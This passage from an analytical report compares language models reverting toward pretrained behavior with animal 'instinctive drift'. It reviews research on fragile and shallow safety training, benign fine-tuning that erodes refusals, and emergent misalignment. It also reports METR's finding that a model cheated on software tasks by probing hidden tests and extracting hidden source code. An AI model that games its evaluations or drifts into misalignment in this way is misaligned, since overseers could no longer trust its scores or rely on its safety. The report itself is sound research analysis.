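Ji and colleagues derived a theorem showing that when a small amount of new text is added to two older collections, the model's fit to each older collection changes in inverse proportion to that collection's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning text, the fit to the fine-tuning text should change about 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

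The theorem applies to a model that fits all the collections together, but developers train on them one after another. This is why a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior despite the much larger volume of pretraining text. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on their experiments.

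### Training forward and backward

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved each model at three points during supervised fine-tuning and collected its answers at each point. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. They counted going backward as easier than going forward if the model made smaller prediction errors while learning the earlier answers than while learning the later ones.

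Backward training had the lower error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three sets of data and three pairs of versions. The largest difference was 0.227 for backward training against 0.323 for forward training, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the earlier answers may simply have been more predictable. Ji and colleagues would need to show that an unrelated model learns both sets of answers equally easily before anyone could attribute the whole difference to resistance.

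A second experiment tested what the paper calls rebound. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but their positivity scores fell faster when the negative training began. The decline then slowed before leveling off. Models first trained to give safe answers behaved similarly when they were later trained on unsafe ones.

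Ji and colleagues interpreted the quick fall as a return toward the pretrained state and the leveling off as a sign that the models were close to it. But the later training directly taught the opposite behavior, so some decline would have happened even if the models had no tendency to revert. Models with more positive training also started higher, so they could fall further.

The rebound was stronger in larger models, across versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger after more pretraining, across versions of one small model trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens. These trends fit the compression argument, but they cover a narrow range, and none of the models in the paper had more than 13 billion parameters.

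### A rebound in both directions

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses elasticity to explain why safety training is fragile. Huang, Chen and Dong tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B toward a behavior, then in the opposite direction, and repeated this with different amounts of initial training.

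The models quickly returned to their baseline however long the initial training had lasted. This confirms that reversion occurs but gives less support to Ji and colleagues' claim that more training makes it faster. The models also reverted when the initial training taught misaligned behavior, with a few steps of training on harmless answers removing most of it.

Huang and colleagues explained this with two forces. A driving force comes from the new training data. A rebound force comes from the model's current behavior and pushes against whatever the model currently favors. In the simplest version of their equations, the rebound force on alignment is

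−*a* × *C*_aligned + (1 − *a*) × *C*_misaligned

Here *a* is the probability of an aligned answer. Each *C* is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities for a set of answers, and is higher when the set is narrower. *C* is 1 if the next token is always the same and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and its misaligned answers are varied, with *C* = 0.1. If its aligned answers always follow one template (*C* = 1), the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, a strong push away from alignment. If its aligned answers are equally varied, the rebound is only −0.08. If a model is instead misaligned 90% of the time, always in the same way, and its aligned answers are varied, the rebound is +0.89, a push back toward alignment.

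This suggests that safety training on varied examples should last longer. Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with four sets of safety examples, ranging from a fixed template to a wide mix of styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster in later training, even when they started out equally safe. This also happened when the later training used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to safety.

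The Alpaca result is important because nothing in that data taught unsafe behavior. But Huang and colleagues had also used Alpaca to teach the base models to follow instructions before safety training began, so some of the decline in safety may have been a return to that earlier fine-tuning rather than to pretraining. Repeating the test with data the models had never seen would help separate the two.

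Training also left traces that remained after the behavior reverted. Huang and colleagues took models whose scores had fallen back to about the baseline and retrained them on the original material. Those with more initial training relearned the behavior faster, so the reverted models differed from the models before training despite their similar scores. Huang and colleagues argued that elasticity alone does not explain this difference.

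They did not measure the two forces directly, because the necessary quantities are too large to compute for these models. Their theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they say its validity at industrial scale is unclear.

### Safety training that changes the first few words

Safety training may be easy to disturb partly because it changes only a small part of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied how models respond to 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

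These openings were nearly enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, people who begin by apologizing and refusing seldom go on to do what was asked, so the base models had already learned how such a text continues.

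Safety training can therefore succeed on most tests by making the model likely to begin with a refusal, while leaving its predictions for the rest of the answer much as they were after pretraining. Qi and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained models at each position in an answer. The differences were much larger in the first few tokens than later on.

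They attributed this to the training material. People who write examples of good answers have no reason to begin with something harmful and then refuse. In reward training, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so it rarely gets trained on what to do after one.

These models are now old, but the general finding remains influential. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) calls the safety training of current models "known to be shallow". It also describes a different design, in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond. In models trained this way, the changes were spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision instead of in the opening words. Qi and colleagues had already shown that suitable examples could extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. Safety training is therefore often shallow, but developers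 can avoid this.

### Safety lost through harmless training

Shallow changes could help explain why fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes makes a model less safe. Qi and colleagues mention that two research groups had observed this by 2024. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews later reports, including cases where models became less safe after training on standard instruction data. This is harder for developers to prevent than the effects of openly harmful data, because the harmless examples pass through filters that look for toxic content.

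*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals in models that respond to audio, even though the models could still detect harmful requests internally.

A return to pretrained behavior is only one possible explanation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes several others. Certain features of the new examples may override safety training, for instance, or the similarity between the new data and the safety data may matter. A safety-trained model may also occupy a "safe basin", a range of parameter settings within which it stays safe. Training for a new task could then move it out of that range if the best settings for the task lie elsewhere.

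On the safe-basin account, the model could become unsafe in a new way, without moving toward its pretrained state. A lower safety score is consistent with either a new kind of unsafe behavior or a return toward pretrained behavior, so researchers would need to compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the base model's across many requests to tell them apart.

### Errors that lean toward likely text

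Pretraining may also affect ordinary mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) proposes that the best way to understand language models is through the problem they were pretrained to solve, which is autoregression, or predicting each token from the ones before it. If a model still relies on such predictions after fine-tuning, its errors should lean toward common text, even when the task requires something unusual.

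Suppose a user asks a model to copy the sentence "The early bird catches the warm" exactly. The instruction and the original sentence favor "warm", say by 50 to 1. But after "The early bird catches the", ordinary text favors "worm", perhaps by 1,000 to 1. If the model multiplied these odds, it would write "worm" 20 times as often as "warm". This calculation has the same form as the one for the reward penalty, with the instruction in place of the reward.

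A fair test of this idea keeps the task the same and changes only how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. Otherwise, a model might do worse on unlikely answers just because they come from harder problems.

Reasoning models might make fewer errors of this kind, because they can write out intermediate steps, which gives them more evidence to weigh against a familiar phrase, and because automatic checks don't reward a fluent wrong answer. But a model also predicts those steps one token at a time, so the same tendency could affect them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2024) examines this question for OpenAI's o1. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both papers, so researchers would have to repeat the tests to find out how strongly current models lean toward likely text.

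### Drifting away from the assistant

A model's behavior can also change within one conversation, with no further training. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speakers and characters, and fine-tuning teaches the model to respond as one of them, usually a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programs, links this default character, or persona, to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

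A position along such a direction is a weighted sum of activations. In a toy model with two activations, a direction might have weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Activations of 3 and 1 give a position of 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. If they change to 1 and 2 later in the conversation, the position falls to 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, which is further from the assistant. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which have thousands of activations.

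The direction seems to represent features of the assistant and of the character types it draws on. The researchers found that people could use certain prompts to deliberately push a model along this direction, away from the assistant, and that the model could also drift away during some natural conversations.

In these cases the model's parameters do not change, so a new conversation starts from the same model as before, unlike in the reversion that Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied, where further training changed the parameters. A model that drifts along the axis has not necessarily returned to the behavior of its base version. It may have adopted another persona that the conversation made more likely.

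### When narrow training has broad effects

Further training can also change a model's behavior broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the harmful behavior extends far beyond the narrow task the models learned.

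Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational material. This suggests that neither the flaws in the code nor fine-tuning on code was enough by itself to cause the misalignment. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the training data gave people flawed code without a legitimate reason.

A change of persona explains these comparisons better than the idea that any further training simply exposes the pretrained model. If any further training did that, secure code should have had much the same effect as insecure code. Handing over unsafe code without explanation suggests a careless or malicious character. In 2025 another group, Wang and colleagues, reported that internal features related to personas control emergent misalignment. Pretraining would still matter on this account, because the model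 learned from it what such characters are like, but the insecure code would determine which of them appears.

Later work has reproduced the effect and examined how well it can be reversed. Huang and colleagues, who measured misalignment with 44 test prompts, found that training on harmless examples largely removed the misalignment, but that it came back quickly when the models were given the harmful examples again.

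Recovery may also be incomplete. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) studied a model that responds to images as well as text. In one example, the narrowly trained model invented a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the researchers' scoring system gave the answer 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless data, its answer to the same prompt was judgmental and stereotyped, and scored 55. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to test a retrained model on more than the task that caused the problem.

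## Is this the same thing as instinctive drift?

The essay *Feralisation*, by the pseudonymous blogger xianyangcb, compares language models to feral pigs. Xianyangcb writes that pigs released into the wild start to become hairier and more aggressive in less than a generation, whereas feral dogs never turn back into wolves. The essay argues that a model that keeps learning after its release could similarly lose the harmlessness that its developers trained into it. But feral pigs change after leaving the farm, while the Brelands' pigs changed during daily training for food. The essay doesn't discuss the Brelands, and the comparison with instinctive drift that follows is this report's own.

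Other writers use "drift" more broadly. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagine an AI agent whose long-term memory gradually changes its values while its developers patch each problem with more fine-tuning. The agent's values could change in any direction, whereas the pigs moved toward rooting. A commenter on *Will AI systems drift into misalignment* expects a model to move back toward its base version if something breaks its fine-tuning. The commenter would not call it drift if a model learned the wrong goal because its developers rewarded it for that goal.

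### Four tests from the pig

The pigs' history suggests four tests for instinctive drift:

- The learner mastered the trained task.
- Its performance then fell while the same reward rule stayed in force.
- A specific older pattern of behavior replaced the trained one.
- The replacement cost the learner reward.

The reward rule matters because changing it can easily make a trained behavior decline. If the Brelands had started feeding their pigs for rooting, an increase in rooting would have been ordinary operant conditioning, and if they had stopped feeding them for carrying coins, the loss of carrying would have been extinction. Training a model on new examples also changes what counts as a correct answer, and the model may lose earlier learning as a result. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, can happen without any pull toward older behavior.

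These tests are so strict that only the pigs, out of the Brelands' five main cases, clearly pass all four. The raccoon, for example, had trouble from the moment the box appeared, and the dancing chicken lost no food. A language model could therefore fail the tests and still do something that resembles the animals' misbehavior.

### Applying the tests to language models

The best evidence that a specific older pattern returns comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behavior. Later training as an assistant shrank these effects but did not remove them.

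The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless material, and *Alignment Pretraining* reports that the models moved back toward their misalignment rates from before assistant training. Models trained on more negative material about AI became more misaligned, while those trained on only positive material became more aligned. General damage from fine-tuning cannot easily explain changes in opposite directions. However, the harmless material had replaced the assistant training, so the reward rule had changed.

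The table applies the tests to this result and to the findings described earlier.

| Finding | Mastered first? | Fell under the same reward rule? | Specific older pattern? | Did it cost reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or safe behavior fades after training on its opposite | Yes | No, the new examples taught the opposite | Partly, since scores moved toward the starting point | No |
| Misaligned behavior fades after training on harmless answers | Yes | No, the examples changed | Partly, for the same reason | No |
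| Safety weakens after harmless fine-tuning | Yes | No, the training no longer covered safety | Possibly, but other damage could explain it | No |
| Misalignment rates return after harmless fine-tuning | Largely | No, the training changed | Yes | No |
| Safety depends mainly on the first few words | Yes | No decline | Yes, if the opening changes | No reward at stake |
| Errors lean toward common text | Not always | No decline shown | Yes | It costs accuracy |
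| A model leaves its assistant persona during a conversation | Yes | No reward in force | Sometimes, but it may be a different persona | No reward at stake |
| Insecure code causes broad misalignment | Yes, for safe behavior | No, the examples changed | Unclear | No |
| Older answers survive under a divergence penalty | Sometimes | No decline | Yes | Yes, it costs task reward |
| Reward training becomes unstable | Unclear | Possibly | Not shown | Unclear |

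None of these findings passes all four tests. Five of the ten fail the second test because the training changed before the behavior did. Those five may be closer to resurgence, in which an animal returns to an older learned response after a newer one stops earning food.

The unstable training that Shah and colleagues observed comes closest to meeting the reward rule, because the models were still earning reward for solving math problems. It would count as drift only if the models first mastered the problems and then returned to a recognizable pretrained habit. These studies mostly addressed other questions, so they are weak evidence that true drift never happens in language models.

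The divergence penalty passes a different pair of tests. It can keep some older answers in use even though they earn less task reward. But with a fixed penalty, their share should settle at a steady level, much as a fixed Pavlovian weight ω holds the simulated pigeon at a steady rate of pecking, so neither produces mastery followed by decline.

Reward training can also move a model away from its older behavior. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines models trained with rewards from automatic checks that develop new but internally consistent ways of using language. It suggests that training on unfamiliar reasoning tasks produced the unreadable text other researchers had found in leading models' reasoning. The pigs' behavior also changed under reward, but it moved back toward older habits, whereas these models moved away from the human text of pretraining.

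### Cheating a scorer

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. A model that does this may neglect its task as obviously as the pig that rooted at its coin, but the model gains reward by doing so, while the pig lost food. The animal equivalent would be a pig that learned to set off the feeder by bumping the bank.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, documented cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Some of the model's intermediate submissions exploited the testing system to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

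The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

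Under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, the model's cheating lowered its score. The cheating still doesn't qualify as instinctive drift, because the score came from an evaluation and did not train the model, and METR's evidence does not link the cheating to a habit from pretraining. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

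A developer watching reward during training would see drift as a falling score, while successful reward hacking could look like improvement. A better scorer could remove the incentive to cheat, but it might not prevent drift, since the pigs drifted even though they were rewarded only for depositing coins.

### Similar cues, different causes

Language models and the Brelands' animals both start training with a strong tendency toward certain behavior. Particular cues can trigger that behavior, which then competes with what the current task requires. For example, the start of a familiar proverb can lead a model to write the usual ending when a user has asked for a different one.

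However, a familiar phrase already makes a particular ending more likely before fine-tuning begins, whereas a coin means nothing to a pig until training makes it a signal for food. The phrase is therefore more like the moving insect that a rat will chase without special training.

Food also has two roles in the pigs' task. It rewards carrying the coin, and it helps bring out rooting by making the coin a signal for food. In Dayan and colleagues' equations, each meal the pigeon earns by withholding a peck strengthens the bird's attraction to the key. Reward in language-model training normally has only the first role. A program uses the reward score to adjust the model, which has no hunger for the score to satisfy and no feeding system for it to activate.

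This is the most important difference, because it means the main explanation for why success at the pigs' task could strengthen rooting does not apply to language models. A developer could put scores into a model's prompts, and the model might respond to them, but it would be responding to text about reward, which would need a separate explanation.

Fine-tuning also changes the same weights that hold the pretrained behavior, whereas training a pig to carry coins changes its brain but not its genes. In principle, this makes a model's older behavior easier to alter. In practice, safety training often leaves much of it in place, as Qi and colleagues found when they compared models' predictions later in an answer.

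### Whether pretraining corresponds to evolution

The main reason to treat pretraining as the counterpart of evolution is that both help predict later behavior. McCoy and colleagues explain models' errors by the problem that pretraining prepared them to solve, and the Brelands thought trainers needed to know an animal's evolutionary history to predict its behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* adds experimental support because the researchers controlled the pretraining and found that its effects survived later training. Dunlap and Stephens similarly controlled which signals were reliable for 40 generations of fruit flies.

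Ji and colleagues suggest that this persistence may be due to the much larger quantity of pretraining data. They compare the model to a region that favors its large city over its villages when resources are limited. This explanation depends on how much data supports each behavior and does not require an inherited drive.

One objection to comparing pretraining with evolution is that pretraining is a form of learning. Evolution gave the pig its senses, appetites and ability to learn, and the pig then learned from its own experience. On this view, evolution corresponds more closely to the developers' choice of a model's design and training method, while pretraining corresponds to the pig's early life. Developers also choose the text and the tasks, which makes training more like selective breeding than natural selection.

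Verplanck's argument weakens part of this objection. If there is no meaningful line between innate and learned behavior, a repertoire learned in pretraining can serve as the older one. For the four tests, it is enough that the repertoire existed first and that researchers can recognize it when it returns.

xianyangcb raises a different problem. The essay argues that training a model to be harmless shifts all of its weights, so this training is more than a layer of politeness over an untouched older nature. It expects continual learning to undo harmlessness mainly because new conditions will favor other behavior. If so, a model that lost its harmlessness would be adapting to a new reward rule, with no need for its pretrained behavior to return.

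Pretraining therefore compares reasonably well to evolution as a source of older behavior, but poorly as a source of motivation. The comparison can help a researcher guess what a model will do when its later training fails, but it gives no reason to expect that training to fail while the model is still being rewarded for the trained behavior.

### An experiment that could detect drift

To test for true drift, researchers could create the older habit themselves. They could invent several hundred proverbs and pretrain two small models on text that differed only in how the proverbs ended. One model's text might often include "The slow goat finds the gate", and the other's "The slow goat finds the well". The researchers would then train both models to copy sentences exactly, including "The slow goat finds the lamp", with a reward of 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else.

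Each model would train until it copied at least 95% of new sentences correctly on several checks. The researchers would then continue training for many times as long as that had taken, keeping the tasks, difficulty and reward rule the same. This would avoid the growing demands that complicate the pigs' case.

If drift occurred, each model would start writing its own familiar ending and lose reward for it. Suppose each model's accuracy on the proverbs fell from 97% to 70%, or 30 errors in every 100 attempts. If 25 of those errors were "gate" in the first model and "well" in the second, pretraining would be the likely source. If the models instead made assorted errors, or became just as bad at copying ordinary sentences, general damage would be more likely.

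*Your model organisms might be fried* warns that deliberately teaching a model a behavior can cause that kind of damage, making the model less coherent and less capable. In *Alignment drift notes*, Westover proposes tracking a model throughout fine-tuning and checking separately for a severe loss of ability, for example with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The researchers should leave out the divergence penalty in the main runs. With the penalty, returning to an older answer can lower the task reward but still raise the total that training maximizes, so the return would not clearly be a net loss. They should also repeat the experiment with several pairs of models, because a single run could decline by chance and the Brelands saw the problem in one pig after another.

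If the researchers also examined the models' internal activity, they would need to compare it with that of a model fine-tuned on harmless data, because *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal readings change after fine-tuning of any kind. In the proverb experiment, the comparison model could get the same amount of training but copy only ordinary sentences. The paper also suggests that reasoning before an answer can hide a change that appears in direct answers, so the researchers should test the models with and without reasoning.

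A standard training method might well prevent the decline. GRPO, for instance, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, every difference is zero and the reward has no effect. If one answer reverts to "gate", the average is 15/16, or about 0.94. That answer then scores 0.94 below average and each correct answer 0.06 above it, so training pushes against the old ending as soon as it appears in the group.

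Drift would have to overcome that correction repeatedly. If both models still drifted toward their own familiar endings, the researchers would need to find what strengthened the older habit while the newer one was succeeding. In the pigs, the coin's connection with food may have done this.
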